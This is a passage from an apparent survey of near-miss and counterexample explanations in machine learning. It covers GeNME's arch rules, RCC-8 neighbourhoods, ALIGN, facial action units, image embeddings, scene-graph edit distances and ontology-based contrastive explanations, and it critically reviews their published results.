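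The search also makes such errors more common among the results than in the data. Suppose a collection has 100 arches and five structures that differ from them only in having touching pillars. The extractor misreads the contact between pillars one time in ten and gets everything else right. It will mark about ten real arches and four or five of the true near misses as having touching pillars, so about two-thirds of the "near misses" in the results will be arches. GeNME cannot detect these errors, because it decides what is not an arch by applying the learned rule to the same faulty facts. Where people have labelled the scenes, a simple remedy is to show only counterexamples that are also labelled negative.

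Errors also add up across the parts of a rule. The arch rule needs two support relations and one gap. If the extractor gets each right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time.

### GeNME on the arches

Rabold and colleagues avoided these problems by supplying the facts, so their experiment on arches tests only the ranking. They assumed a rule with nine conditions. A structure A is an arch if it contains three blocks, a wedge X and two bricks Y and Z, and each brick supports the wedge. The bricks must also not touch, which is written `not_meets(Y, Z, A)`. This rule is stricter than the final concept of Winston's program, which allowed a brick on top. Three of the six structures are arches, which leaves three candidate counterexamples. The rewriting filters swap `meets` with `not_meets` and `supports` with `supported_by`, changing all occurrences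 at once.

The run needed one adjustment. The rule names two shapes, wedge and brick, and a structure with a brick roof could never satisfy it, however the other conditions changed. Rabold and colleagues therefore replaced each named shape with a variable, so that the search could vary it. That makes seven variables: the structure, its three blocks and their three shapes. With `struct1` as the reference case, GeNME returned all three candidates:

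| Structure | What it looks like | Altered relation | Variables that differ | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `struct4` | wedge on two bricks that touch | `not_meets ↦ meets` | structure | 1 |
| `struct6` | brick on two bricks that touch | `not_meets ↦ meets` | structure, roof, roof's shape | 3 |
| `struct5` | two separate bricks standing on a third | `supports ↦ supported_by` | structure, roof, roof's shape | 3 |

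Putting `struct4` first is clearly right, since it lacks only the gap between the pillars. The explanation for `struct6` is less satisfactory because the altered relation suggests that the fault is the touching pillars, but the brick roof also breaks the original rule. A person who followed the explanation and moved the pillars apart would still not have an arch under that rule. Replacing the shapes with variables let GeNME find this case, but it also meant that the altered condition no longer included the fault in the roof.

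The run also shows that a badly defined opposite could easily spoil a result. The paper prints the definition of `supported_by` with a negation, so one block counts as supported by another whenever the facts do *not* include the second supporting the first. Under that definition, every block supports itself, and the published explanation for `struct5` would fail. The negation is presumably a misprint, because the results fit the ordinary definition.

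### What degree measures in a scene

The low degree of `struct4` depends on names as well as on its shape. Its roof is named `a1` and its pillars `b` and `c`, as in `struct1`, so only the name of the structure changes. That is reasonable if somebody pushed the pillars of one arch together and recorded the result. But if the second scene is a photograph of three other blocks, which the extractor names `d`, `e` and `f`, then the structure, the roof and both pillars count as different, and the degree is 4. The scene looks the same, but it now ranks behind the structure with the brick roof and the one with its support reversed.

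If every scene has its own block names, `struct4` again ranks first, with degree 4, while the other two have degree 5. All three cases change the structure and its three blocks, so only the shape of the roof makes their degrees differ. A structure with two bricks standing on a wedge would therefore tie with `struct4`, even though it reverses both support relations.

Even the order of the arguments in a fact can affect the degree. The list for `struct4` contains `meets(b, c, struct4)` and not `meets(c, b, struct4)`, although either would describe the scene equally well because touching is mutual. With the second version, GeNME would have to swap the two pillars to satisfy the rule, and the degree would rise from 1 to 3.

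Degree made more sense for the family examples, where keeping Kate in place gives the listener a familiar person to compare. Block labels in a photograph don't provide that familiarity. A measure for scenes should first match the blocks in one scene to those in the other, then compare their relations, for instance by counting the edits needed to turn one description into the other.

### Relations that are close to each other

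Counting changed relations still gives every change the same weight. Moving an object to the opposite side of another would count the same as moving it until the two touch. Research on qualitative spatial reasoning, which describes space by relations such as "inside" instead of coordinates, offers a finer measure.

Two relations are *conceptual neighbours* if one can change continuously into the other without any third relation holding in between. In *Qualitative Spatial Reasoning* (Freksa, 1991), "A is left of B" is a neighbour of "A touches B on the left" but not of "A is right of B", because A must pass through other relations to get from the left of B to the right.

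The best-known set of relations between regions is RCC-8, short for "region connection calculus". Exactly one of its eight relations holds between any two regions. Wolter and Kreutzmann (2015), in *Analogical Representation of RCC-8 for Neighborhood-Based Qualitative Spatial Reasoning*, give the neighbours for regions that can move, deform, grow and shrink:

| Relation of region a to region b | Code | Neighbours |
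|---|---|---|
| apart | DC | EC |
| touching from outside | EC | DC, PO |
| partly overlapping | PO | EC, TPP, TPPI, EQ |
| a inside b, touching its edge | TPP | PO, NTPP, EQ |
| a inside b, clear of its edge | NTPP | TPP, EQ |
| identical | EQ | PO, TPP, NTPP, TPPI, NTPPI |
| b inside a, touching its edge | TPPI | PO, NTPPI, EQ |
| b inside a, clear of its edge | NTPPI | TPPI, EQ |

The distance between two relations is then the smallest number of steps from one to the other. Take the concept "inside the parking bay", with a car seen from above as region a and the painted bay as region b. In the reference case, the car stands well within the lines (NTPP). A car keeps its size and is smaller than the bay, so it can never coincide with the bay or contain it. That leaves a single chain of relations:

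- One step away (TPP), the car touches the line from within. It is still inside, so this is not a counterexample.
- Two steps away (PO), the car straddles the line.
- Three steps away (EC), the car is outside and just touches the line.
- Four steps away (DC), the car is somewhere else altogether.

The straddling car is the near miss, and it shows that having part of the car in the bay is not enough. The car across the road does not show this, because no part of it is in the bay.

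None of the works cited here orders counterexamples for explanations in this way, so the example is an illustration, not an established method. The closest use that Wolter and Kreutzmann mention is retrieving spatial arrangements by similarity. Experiments would be needed to show whether people find the straddling car more helpful than the distant one.

The ordering depends on which changes are possible. Unlike the car, a puddle in a courtyard can grow, so it can go directly from lying well inside the courtyard (NTPP) to filling it exactly (EQ), and from there to covering it and everything around it (NTPPI). NTPPI is therefore two steps from NTPP, and so is PO, where the puddle has spilled over one side. Most people would probably call the small spill a much nearer miss than the flood.

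Counting steps also ignores the amount of overlap. A car with one tyre over the line and a car that is half out of the bay both count as overlapping, so ranking them requires a measure of distance or area. The two touching relations, by contrast, are too precise, since they hold only when the edges meet exactly. Outlines taken from an image seldom meet exactly, and a person may see no difference between a car that touches the line and one that stops just short of it.

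A counterexample one step from the reference case isolates the boundary of the concept best, but it is also the one that the viewer and the machine are most likely to classify differently. Freksa imagines two people describing fish in an aquarium to each other from different positions, and notes that a gradual change of viewpoint shifts a relation at most to one of its neighbours. So two people may well disagree about whether a car is touching the line, but they are unlikely to disagree about whether it is in the bay or across the road. An extractor whose outlines are slightly off will probably also confuse only neighbouring relations.

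### Several relations at once

For the arches, the neighbourhood measure fixes the most obvious fault of degree. Going from pillars that stand apart (DC) to pillars that touch (EC) takes one step, so `struct4` is one step from `struct1` regardless of the names of its blocks or the order in which they are listed.

RCC-8 cannot distinguish `struct5`, where the support is reversed, from `struct1`. In each structure, two blocks stand apart and a third touches both, and RCC-8 describes contact and containment but not up and down. Capturing the difference requires a second set of relations for direction, in which "above" and "below" are not neighbours, and neither are "left of" and "right of". The brick roof of `struct6` requires another comparison, because a neighbourhood graph of spatial relations does not specify how many steps a wedge is from a brick. A designer who wants a single ranking has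 to decide how to weigh these differences against one another.

Relations also constrain one another. If a coin is in a purse and the purse is in a bag, taking the purse out of the bag takes the coin out as well. This could count as one change or two, and Wolter and Kreutzmann leave the choice to whoever defines the measure. They contribute a way to find changes that keep the whole arrangement possible. An earlier approach generated changes and then discarded the impossible ones, and its search grew exponentially with the number of relations that had to change. Their method represents the regions and their overlaps as a graph, which it updates in polynomial time.

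A program that generates spatial counterexamples instead of looking them up has to check that the relations in each one are consistent. If it changes only one relation, it could describe a scene in which the coin is in the purse, the purse is outside the bag and the coin is still in the bag. GeNME looks up recorded scenes, so it cannot return an impossible one like this as long as its recorded scenes are accurate.

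Designers can sometimes find neighbours with machine learning instead of working them out by hand. Cai, Janowicz and Zhu (2022), in *Automatically Discovering Conceptual Neighborhoods Using Machine Learning Methods*, trained models on synthetic data and examined which relations the models treated as similar. The results agreed well with the published graphs for both space and time. Some similarities were asymmetric, so the distance from one relation to another could differ from the distance back. A system that used such distances would have to measure them from the reference case to the counterexample.

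### ALIGN and the matching of parts

Neighbourhood steps are useful only once the system has matched the blocks in one scene to those in the other. ALIGN, a learner that McLure and colleagues presented in 2015, does this with a general method called *structural alignment*. ALIGN uses near misses to train itself and does not show them to anyone, but like an explainer, it has to find a similar case on the other side of the concept's boundary.

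For each new training example, ALIGN works as follows:

1. It makes a rough comparison with every stored example by counting how often each relation occurs, and keeps the most promising ones.
2. It aligns the new example with each of these, looking for the pairing of parts that makes the relations match best. The result gets a similarity score between 0 and 1.
3. If the score is above a threshold and the labels differ, it derives candidate requirements and prohibitions from the relations left unmatched.
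4. When it later merges similar members of a concept, it drops every requirement that some member lacks and every prohibition that some member violates.

The 2010 paper compares two scenes in an example directly relevant to the arches above. The first scene is an arch with a wedge `a` on pillars `b` and `c`, which stand on the ground `d`. The second is not an arch. It has a block `e` on pillars `f` and `g`, which touch each other and stand on the ground `h`. The program paired `a` with `e`, `b` with `f`, `c` with `g` and `d` with `h`, although the scenes have no names in common. GeNME's degree would have counted each of these pairings as a change.

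The program then wrongly inferred that an arch must have a wedge on top, because the roof had changed from a wedge to a block and the pillars had come together. It dropped this requirement only after it had merged this arch with a second one whose roof was a block.

These two scenes show the same contrast as `struct1` and `struct6`. GeNME's rule requires the wedge, but in the 2010 example the wedge is irrelevant. Someone who sees only the two pictures cannot know which rule applies. A person learning the concept from this pair would need a sentence stating the difference, or another arch, whereas `struct4` would at least isolate the gap.

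The 2015 experiments compared ALIGN with two reduced versions of itself. One merged similar examples without using near misses. The other did neither and gave each new case the label of the most similar stored example. The first data set was the 44 sketches, 16 of which deliberately belonged to no category, such as false arches and false triangles. The sketches had on average 4.5 objects and 31 facts each. Guessing would have given 21% accuracy. The two reduced versions did equally well, so merging examples brought no gain by itself, and ALIGN's whole improvement over them came from near misses.

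The second data set contained map regions from a strategy game, ten for each of six categories. The version that only looked up the most similar example was right 53% of the time, against 77% for ALIGN at its best. The lookup version was not significantly worse than the version that merged examples, so here too the clear gain came from adding near misses. Both data sets are well suited to testing near misses, because an isthmus looks much like a strait with land and water exchanged, and the two are easily confused when judged by similarity alone.

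McLure and colleagues also varied how similar two examples had to be before ALIGN compared them. With a low threshold, the program accepted more distant pairs and formed more hypotheses, most of them about incidental differences. With a very high threshold, it merged too few examples to eliminate its bad hypotheses. The first result agrees with the argument for near misses in explanations, since a distant comparison leaves more differences to sort through, but the program had further examples to correct its hypotheses, which a person who sees only one counterexample lacks.

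An explainer has an advantage over ALIGN here, because it already has the learned rule. It could align the two scenes to find all their differences, then report only those that appear in the rule. For `struct6`, it would report both the touching pillars and the brick roof. It would ignore a difference in colour, and the blocks' names would not affect the result.

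## Selecting counterexamples from recorded cases

Selecting counterexamples from recorded cases avoids impossible ones. This matters most when features depend on one another in ways that nobody has written down. For example, if a program lowers the age of a 60-year-old who has had diabetes for forty years to 30, it describes someone who fell ill ten years before birth. A programmer can forbid that particular change, but medical records contain many such dependencies.

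Explanations of image classifiers have the same problem. A method by Vandenhende and colleagues produced the explanation that a gray catbird would count as a mockingbird if its wing were striped. Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *Structure Your Data*, point out that the edited bird would still have the catbird's gray breast and the ring around its eye, and that no mockingbird in the collection has both.

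A search for the most similar case usually returns one even when none is close, so the system should show the user how similar the case is or require a minimum similarity. In medicine, the counterexample also comes from a real patient, whose face or record the hospital may not be allowed to show.

The main choice is how to measure similarity. A program can compare cases as sets of features, as points in a neural network's internal space, or as graphs, and it may select a different counterexample from the same records with each method.

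### Sets of facial movements

Finzel and colleagues used 37 video sequences of faces in pain and 93 of faces showing disgust. The two expressions are easy to confuse, which matters most for patients who cannot describe their pain, such as those who are sedated or have dementia. Experts had labelled the sequences with *action units*, the numbered muscle movements of a standard coding system. For example, unit 4 is lowering the brows and unit 43 is closing the eyes.

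The attribute version of the method describes a sequence only by which movements occur, while the relational version describes how they are related in time, with interval relations such as "overlaps" and "starts with". An ILP system learned separate rules from each type of description. One attribute rule classifies a sequence as pain if the brows lower, the cheeks rise and the eyelids tighten. One relational rule requires the brow lowering to overlap with the eye closing.

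To explain a pain sequence, the method then works as follows:

1. It fills in the learned rule with the movements in the sequence. The result, a *trace*, contains only the features that the rule uses.
2. It turns the trace into a set. In the attribute version, each element combines a movement, its intensity and a number that separates repeated occurrences.
3. It compares this set with the sets for the correctly classified disgust sequences. The most similar sequence is the near miss and the least similar is the far miss.
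4. It lists the differences between the two sets as the explanation.

Finzel and colleagues tried two measures of similarity. Here |*A*| is the number of elements in a set *A*, *A* ∩ *B* is the set of elements that *A* and *B* share, and *A* ∪ *B* is the set of elements in at least one of them.

- Jaccard coefficient: |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|
- Overlap coefficient: |*A* ∩ *B*| / min(|*A*|, |*B*|)

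Both range from 0 to 1, but they can disagree badly when the sets differ in size. Take a pain sequence with four features: lowered brows, raised cheeks, tightened lids and closed eyes. Suppose the records contain two disgust sequences:

| Disgust sequence | Shared features | Jaccard | Overlap | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowered brows only | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/1 = 1 | 3 |
| lowered brows, raised cheeks, tightened lids, wrinkled nose | 3 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2 |

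The face with a single movement gets a perfect overlap coefficient, because the coefficient divides by the size of the smaller set and doesn't count what else the larger set contains. The Jaccard similarity is higher for the second face, which is the better counterexample because it differs from the pain sequence only in that the nose wrinkles and the eyes stay open.

The example also shows how similarity relates to the length of an explanation. If the explanation lists every feature that only one of the two cases has, its length is

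|*A* ∪ *B*| − |*A* ∩ *B*| = (1 − *J*) · |*A* ∪ *B*|

where *J* is the Jaccard coefficient. For a given total number of features, a higher Jaccard coefficient therefore *means* a shorter explanation. The overlap coefficient has no such link to length.

Finzel and colleagues compared the lengths of explanations for near and far misses. They also ran a baseline that used everything recorded about a sequence, and not only the features in the rules. The average numbers of features per explanation were:

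| Features compared | Jaccard, near | Jaccard, far | Overlap, near | Overlap, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| movements used by the rules | 4.52 | 6.72 | 4.65 | 6.21 |
| all recorded movements | 7.92 | 18.92 | 8.69 | 12.33 |
| all recorded time relations | 50.68 | 99.88 | 69.76 | 57.49 |

The last row contradicts their conclusion that near misses give considerably shorter explanations in every setting. With all time relations and the overlap coefficient, explanations from near misses are longer, at 69.76 features against 57.49. The likely reason is the fault in the small example above. The number of relations grows much faster than the number of movements (5 movements form 10 pairs, and 15 form 105), so relational sets differ greatly in size. The overlap coefficient will match a long sequence with a short one contained in it, and the explanation then has to list everything else in the long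 one.

Restricting the comparison to features in the rules shortened the explanations more than choosing a near miss did. Far-miss explanations that used only those features averaged 6.72 features, while near-miss explanations that used all recorded movements averaged 7.92. A designer who wants short explanations should therefore filter the features by the rules before looking for the nearest case.

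The overlap coefficient also produces more ties, returning an average of 3.58 equally near sequences for the rule-based attributes, compared with 1.75 for Jaccard. Both measures ignore how large a difference in intensity is. Each feature includes its intensity, so a slightly stronger frown counts as a different feature, just as a wrinkled nose does.

The method found no near misses for the time relations used by the rules. The pain and disgust rules had no features in common, so every similarity was zero and there was nothing to rank. Finzel and colleagues take this as a sign that time relations separate the two expressions well. However, the relational rules for disgust covered only 42 of the 93 disgust sequences, and their accuracy was about 61%, below the 72% that would come from labelling every sequence disgust.

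The lack of shared features is also weak evidence about the faces themselves, because a trace contains only what its own rule uses. Two sequences can have many time relations in common even when their traces share none. The baseline found near misses when it compared all the relations, so a system could search with the full set and use the rules only to decide which differences to report.

### Embeddings of teapots and vases

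Comparing sets requires someone to choose the features and label every case. A neural network that classifies images already produces a description of each image, called an *embedding*, which is a list of numbers from one of the network's inner layers. Images that the network treats alike have similar embeddings.

Kaidashova, Finzel and Schmid (2025), in *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification*, used embeddings to explain why a network classified an image as a teapot and not a vase. Their method has six steps:

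1. Train an existing image network further on teapots and vases (622 and 636 images).
2. Compute an embedding for each test image that the network classifies correctly.
3. Take the teapot to be explained and find the vase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the teapot's.
4. For both images, trace the network's decision back to one of its inner layers and score how much each of the layer's 512 units contributed. Each unit counts as a "concept".
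5. Remove the concepts that occur in both images.
6. Name the remaining concepts, if possible, and put them into a sentence: the image is a teapot instead of a vase because it contains these concepts and does not contain those.

The search in step 3 needs no hand-made features, but its result doesn't show why a particular image was selected. Images of two vases may have similar embeddings because of the vases' shape, their glaze or the table they stand on. When cases are described by facial movements, a user can see what two cases have in common. Here the user has to rely on the concepts found in step 4, which come from a separate calculation and were not used to choose the vase.

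Kaidashova and colleagues tested whether explanations are shorter when they use only the concepts most relevant to the decision. They sorted the concepts by relevance and divided the list into four bands, each accounting for a quarter of the total relevance. The median explanation had about 17 concepts in the strongest band, 40 in the next, 78 in the third and 100 in the weakest. The differences were highly significant, and the researchers concluded that strongly relevant concepts separate the classes more efficiently.

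Much of this result follows from how the bands are defined. Suppose an image's relevance scores add up to 100, with one concept scoring 25, two scoring 12.5 each, five scoring 5 each and ten scoring 2.5 each. Each band covers a quarter of the total, so the bands contain 1, 2, 5 and 10 concepts. The weaker bands therefore have more concepts in which two images can differ, even if strong and weak concepts separate the classes equally well. A fairer comparison would use the *proportion* of each band's concepts that the two images do not share.

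Even the shortest explanations, at seventeen concepts, are long for a person to read. That is nearly four times the average for the facial movements, and someone may have to name each concept first.

Kaidashova and colleagues also altered the images in three ways to see whether the length of the explanation stayed the same:

- **Turning the image upside down** made no significant difference in the three strongest bands, although the p-values, between 0.06 and 0.08, were close to the usual threshold of 0.05. In the weakest band, explanations became slightly longer.
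- **Turning it by 10 degrees** changed the length significantly in every band except the weakest, according to their table of test results.
- **Adding random noise** changed the length significantly in all four bands. The paper describes the explanations as shorter in one passage and longer in another, and the signs of the test statistics fit "longer".

A small tilt therefore disturbed the explanations more than a half turn did. But a constant length is a weak test of robustness, because all 17 concepts could change while their number stayed the same. Kaidashova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine which concepts appeared or disappeared.

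A high relevance score also does not prove that the network would have decided differently without the concept. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, check this directly by erasing concepts from the network's internal representation. They define a contrastive explanation as a set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction, where erasing only some of them would not. One such set for images of ships contains "bay" and "countryside". Every concept in the set is needed for the change, which nobody has shown for the 17 concepts in a typical teapot explanation. The check is imperfect because erasing one concept can also alter the strength of others.

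Their method does not retrieve a counterexample, but a system could combine it with retrieval by first finding the most similar vase and then keeping only the differences that change the prediction when erased.

A list of concepts has a more basic limitation when explaining relational concepts. It can show that one image has a spout and a handle, but not that they are on opposite sides. If two images had the same parts in different arrangements, the explanation would be empty unless some unit in the network happened to respond to the arrangement.

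### Pricing the differences between scene graphs

A *scene graph* represents each object in an image as a node and each relation between two objects as a labelled link, such as "riding" between a person and a bicycle. In *Choose your Data Wisely*, Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues (2023) select counterexamples by measuring how much editing it takes to turn one image's description into another's. An edit can replace, add or delete an object label or a relation.

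They price each edit with a hierarchy of words, in which "cat" and "dog" come under "mammal", "ant" comes under "insect", and "mammal" and "insect" both come under "animal". The price of replacing one word with another is the number of steps between them:

- Replacing "cat" with "dog" costs 2 (up to "mammal" and down again).
- Replacing "cat" with "ant" costs 4 (up through "mammal" to "animal", then down through "insect").

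Adding or deleting a word has a weight equal to the word's distance from the top of the hierarchy, so specific words have higher weights than general ones. If "animal" is one level below the top and "cat" is three levels below, adding "animal" has a weight of 1 and adding "cat" has a weight of 3. Users can also set weights by hand. Dervakos and colleagues suggest an infinite weight for changing a person from old to young, since nobody can get younger.

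The *graph edit distance* between two images is the smallest total weight of edits that turns one image's graph into the other's. Suppose the reference case is a pedestrian standing next to a bicycle, and the records contain three people riding. In the hierarchy for this example, "bicycle" and "motorbike" come under "wheeled vehicle", and "helmet" comes under "clothing". "Wheeled vehicle", "clothing" and all the relations are directly below the top.

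| Recorded case | Edits and their prices | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| person riding a bicycle | next to → riding (2) | 2 |
| person riding a motorbike | next to → riding (2), bicycle → motorbike (2) | 4 |
| person in a helmet riding a bicycle | next to → riding (2), add helmet (2), add wearing (1) | 5 |

The person riding a bicycle is the near miss, and the only edit involves the relation that separates riders from pedestrians. The distance does not depend on the names of individual objects, so it avoids the fault that made GeNME's degree unreliable for block scenes.

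The edit weights measure how far apart two words are in general, not how much a difference matters to the concept. Turning "next to" into "riding" has the same weight as turning a bicycle into a motorbike, although only the first makes a pedestrian a rider. If the records contained no plain cyclist, the nearest case would be the motorcyclist, and the explanation would list both edits without showing which one matters to the concept.

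Dervakos and colleagues ran a larger version of this example on 259 photographs from the web, which they had sorted by hand into drivers and pedestrians. A program extracted the objects and relations. Across the edits that turn pedestrians into drivers, the most common addition was riding a wheeled vehicle, followed by wearing a helmet. The edits also removed seats, presumably because a rider hides the seat from view. This difference between the two groups of photographs is real, but it isn't what makes someone a driver.

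If a classifier labels an animal in a forest as wild and an animal in a bedroom as domestic, the edit is "forest" to "bedroom". This does not prove that the classifier would change its answer if the first animal were in a bedroom, because nobody has made that picture. They acknowledge this related limit and suggest using the explanation as a hint, then testing the classifier on photographs of wild animals in bedrooms.

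Searching by the classifier's labels can reveal its mistakes. For one image that a classifier had labelled "bedroom", the nearest image labelled "playhouse" differed only by a child. For another, the nearest "veterinarian's office" differed by a cat. Both retrieved images show bedrooms. They would be useless for teaching someone what a bedroom is, but they show a developer the classifier's errors. Whether to search by the classifier's labels or by people's labels therefore depends on what the explanation is for.

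A classifier that detects COVID-19 from recordings of coughs had a similar flaw. One of the most common edits between negative and positive cases was the speaker's sex. In the data used to train the classifier, 42% of the women and 27% of the men had the disease.

### Finding the nearest graph

Computing the exact edit distance between two graphs is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the graphs grow. Dervakos and colleagues simplify the problem by turning each graph into a collection of sets, one for each object, containing the object and the relations that start from it. For example, a cat eating a fish in water becomes {cat, eating fish}, {fish, in water} and {water}.

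The sets lose some of the picture's structure. Dimitriou and colleagues describe a picture of a person on a motorbike inside a shop, with a second motorbike on the road outside. The sets record that the person is riding a motorbike, that one motorbike is in a store and another is on a road, but not which one the person is riding. So the description fits a customer trying out a motorbike as well as somebody driving down the street. The sets can also be the same for a picture of one cyclist and a picture of many.

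Dimitriou and colleagues keep the graphs whole and approximate the distances instead. They compute the edit distance for about half of all pairs, using a fast approximate method. They then train a graph neural network, which takes graphs as input, to give similar embeddings to graphs that are a short edit distance apart. To explain an image, the system finds the graph from another class with the nearest embedding and computes the edits for that pair only.

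The network often fails to retrieve the case with the smallest edit distance. It ranked that case first for 19% of the bird images and for 25% and 21% of the images in two collections of everyday scenes, and among the top four for 42% to 49% of the images. On the birds, the set-based method and the method of Vandenhende and colleagues each found it only 2% of the time. The new method's explanations for the birds were also somewhat shorter, averaging 10.5 edits, compared with 11.7 and 13.1 for the other two methods.

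Training the network took modestly less time than computing every distance. For the 422 birds, it took 9.1 hours instead of about 12.8, and for the everyday scenes it saved about 14%. With a few hundred cases, it may be simpler to compute all the distances and show the nearest case. Approximation becomes more attractive in large collections, if the network still works well when trained on a much smaller share of the pairs.

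Other networks train without computing distances. In *Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations*, Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues (2024) tested several that learn by compressing graphs and reconstructing them. On densely connected scenes, the best of these ranked the nearest graph first 11% of the time, compared with 25% for a network trained on distances. In *SCENIR*, Chaidos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) presented a network that also learns without precomputed distances but outperforms the earlier networks that need them.

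### How people responded to the retrieved birds

Dervakos and colleagues showed 33 people a photograph of a bird with two counterexamples, one retrieved by their own method and one by Vandenhende and colleagues' method. They asked which was closer in meaning to the first bird, ignoring posture and background. For one classifier, people chose the new method's bird 35% of the time and the other bird 15% of the time, and could not tell 50% of the time. For a second classifier, the figures were 24%, 14% and 63%.

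The results suggest that a search through written descriptions can find birds that people consider at least as similar to the original as those found with access to the classifier's inner layers. They do not support Dervakos and colleagues' conclusion that their explanations are understandable and satisfactory to users, because participants judged only which bird looked closer.

Dimitriou and colleagues repeated the comparison with 33 engineering students aged 19 to 25, none of whom knew anything about bird species. The students preferred the graph method's bird to the set method's in 49% of cases, preferred the set method's in 19% and could not decide in 32%. Against the method of Vandenhende and colleagues, the figures were 48%, 26% and 25%. Both 49% and 48% are just under half, although Dimitriou and colleagues call this a majority. When the students did choose, they chose the graph method's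 bird 72% of the time in the first comparison and 65% in the second. Each student could judge as many birds as they liked, so a few keen students may have strongly influenced the result.

A second experiment with the same students comes closer to measuring understanding. It had three stages:

1. The students saw unlabelled photographs of two bird species, which they had no way to tell apart.
2. They studied training examples of the two species, called A and B, in pairs. Seventeen students saw photographs with their graphs, on which colours marked the edits that turn A into B. The other 16 saw only the graphs and the edits.
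3. They classified the photographs from the first stage as A or B, without any graphs.

The students who had seen photographs were right 93.9% of the time, and those who had seen only graphs were right 89.3% of the time. Dimitriou and colleagues compare both figures with the 82.1% that Vandenhende and colleagues reported for their own explanations.

The first figure is hard to interpret because those 17 students had also seen labelled photographs of both species, and people can learn to tell two birds apart from these alone. Without a group that saw the photographs but no graphs, we can't tell how much the explanations added. The comparison with 82.1% is also unequal because learners in the earlier study saw only the important regions of each photograph, with the rest blurred.

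The result for the students who saw only graphs is better evidence. They had never seen a labelled photograph, so they must have learned the difference from the graphs and applied it to real birds. Guessing would have given about 50%. But the graphs described each bird in full, including the shape of its beak and the colours of its parts, and the students might have done as well from those descriptions without the marked edits. Since every group saw near misses, the experiment also cannot show whether students learn better from near misses than from far ones.

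People and classifiers may disagree about which case is a near miss. Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *V-CECE*, returned to generating counterexamples, using an image model that makes one edit at a time. In one driving scene that called for a stop, the system removed a car. The people in the study then judged that the driver could go, and a large vision-language model classified the scene the same way. A convolutional network kept classifying it as "stop" until further edits had heavily altered the image.

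Selecting a counterexample from the records could have hidden this disagreement. The search might have returned a clear road that the convolutional network labels "go", with the missing car as the main difference from the original scene. A user would reasonably have concluded that the car was the reason for stopping, although removing it did not change the network's answer.

### Explanation length as a measure

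Length is a popular measure of quality because a program can count it without human participants. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which presents another method for bird images, still reports a drop from 3.5 to 3.0 edits as an improvement. But existing methods often trade off the size of explanations against their quality and the share of cases they can explain, according to *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, 2026), which compares six methods that explain a network's decision by editing the input graph.

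A good argument for short explanations is that they leave fewer possible reasons why two cases belong to different classes. Suppose the cases differ in *n* features and nobody says which of them matter. Any non-empty combination of the differences could be the reason, which leaves 2^*n* − 1 possibilities. Seven differences leave 127 possibilities, five leave 31 and one leaves a single possibility. The explanations of pain averaged 6.72 features for far misses and 4.52 for near misses, so choosing the nearer case rules out many possibilities. It still leaves far more than an arch whose pillars touch, which differs from a correct arch in only one feature.

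An explanation can also be short because it leaves out relevant information. For example, GeNME's explanation for the block structure with touching pillars and a brick roof mentions only the pillars. Kaidashova and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, and add that a longer explanation may contain something the reader needs.

The count also depends on what the designer treats as one difference. In Dimitriou and colleagues' random selection of everyday scenes, the graph method and the set method retrieved different images about a quarter of the time. In those cases, the graph method needed slightly more edits (19.9 against 19.4), but their total weight was lower (181 against 187). The set method is better if the reader has to work through every edit, and the graph method is better if small changes of meaning are easier to follow than large ones. These figures don't show which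 of these is true of people.

Finzel and colleagues planned experiments on whether their explanations help to teach the difference between pain and disgust, but their published results cover only explanation length and classification accuracy. The students who learned birds from graphs alone give some reason to doubt that length is the main obstacle. They classified about nine in ten photographs correctly, even though the method's explanations for birds averaged more than ten edits. They had studied several pairs of the same two species, so they could notice which edits kept recurring and ignore the rest. A short list of differences probably matters much more to someone who sees only one counterexample.

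## Contrasting two individuals with an ontology

The methods described so far search for a counterexample, but often the person asking already has one in mind. A job applicant who did not get an interview may want to know why a particular colleague did, and a comparison with a third applicant would not answer that question.

Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Tell the Difference?*, answer such questions with an *ontology*, a formal statement of a domain's concepts and the rules that connect them. They use description logics, a family of languages for describing individuals, the concepts they belong to and the relations between them. The ontology and a set of recorded facts make up a *knowledge base*. The method takes a knowledge base, a concept and two individuals, called the reference case and the foil. The reference case belongs to the concept according to the knowledge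 base, and the foil does not.

"Does not" is a weaker claim here than it was for the family tree, because description logics do not make the closed-world assumption. Anything that the knowledge base neither implies nor rules out is unknown. The foil is therefore an individual that cannot be proved to belong to the concept, though it may in fact belong.

### Why Alice and not Bob

In the paper's main example, three rules decide who gets an interview:

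- A qualified person who has published in a journal gets an interview.
- Anybody who leads a group or has funding is qualified.
- A postdoc cannot lead a group.

Alice has published in AIJ, which is a journal. She leads the KR group and has funding from the NSF. Bob is a postdoc who has published at AAAI, which the knowledge base does not list as a journal. It follows that Alice gets an interview, but not that Bob does.

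Existing methods treat this as two questions. To explain why Alice got an interview, they look for a *justification*, a minimal set of statements that implies the conclusion. One justification is that she published in AIJ and leads the KR group. To explain why Bob did not, they use *abduction*, which looks for missing facts that would have led to the conclusion. One answer is that he would have got an interview if AAAI were a journal and he had funding. Both answers are correct, but the first mentions a group and the second mentions funding, so Bob cannot tell whether he needed a group, funding or both.

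The joint answer avoids this by applying one pattern to both people: *x* published at *y*, *y* is a journal, and *x* has funding from *z*. It has five parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Commonality | conditions that both individuals meet | *x* published at *y* |
| Difference | conditions that the foil lacks | *y* is a journal; *x* has funding from *z* |
| Evidence for the reference case | what the variables stand for | Alice, AIJ, the NSF |
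| Evidence for the foil | what the variables stand for | Bob, AAAI, an invented funder |
| Conflict set | recorded facts that contradict what the foil lacks | empty |

Alice and Bob have both published, but only Alice's publication is in a journal, and only Alice has funding. The funder in Bob's evidence is a placeholder because the records contain no funder for him.

For the exact definition, let *T* be the rules, *F* the recorded facts and *q* the whole pattern. Write *q*(Alice) and *q*(Bob) for the pattern filled in with each person's evidence. An explanation has to meet five conditions:

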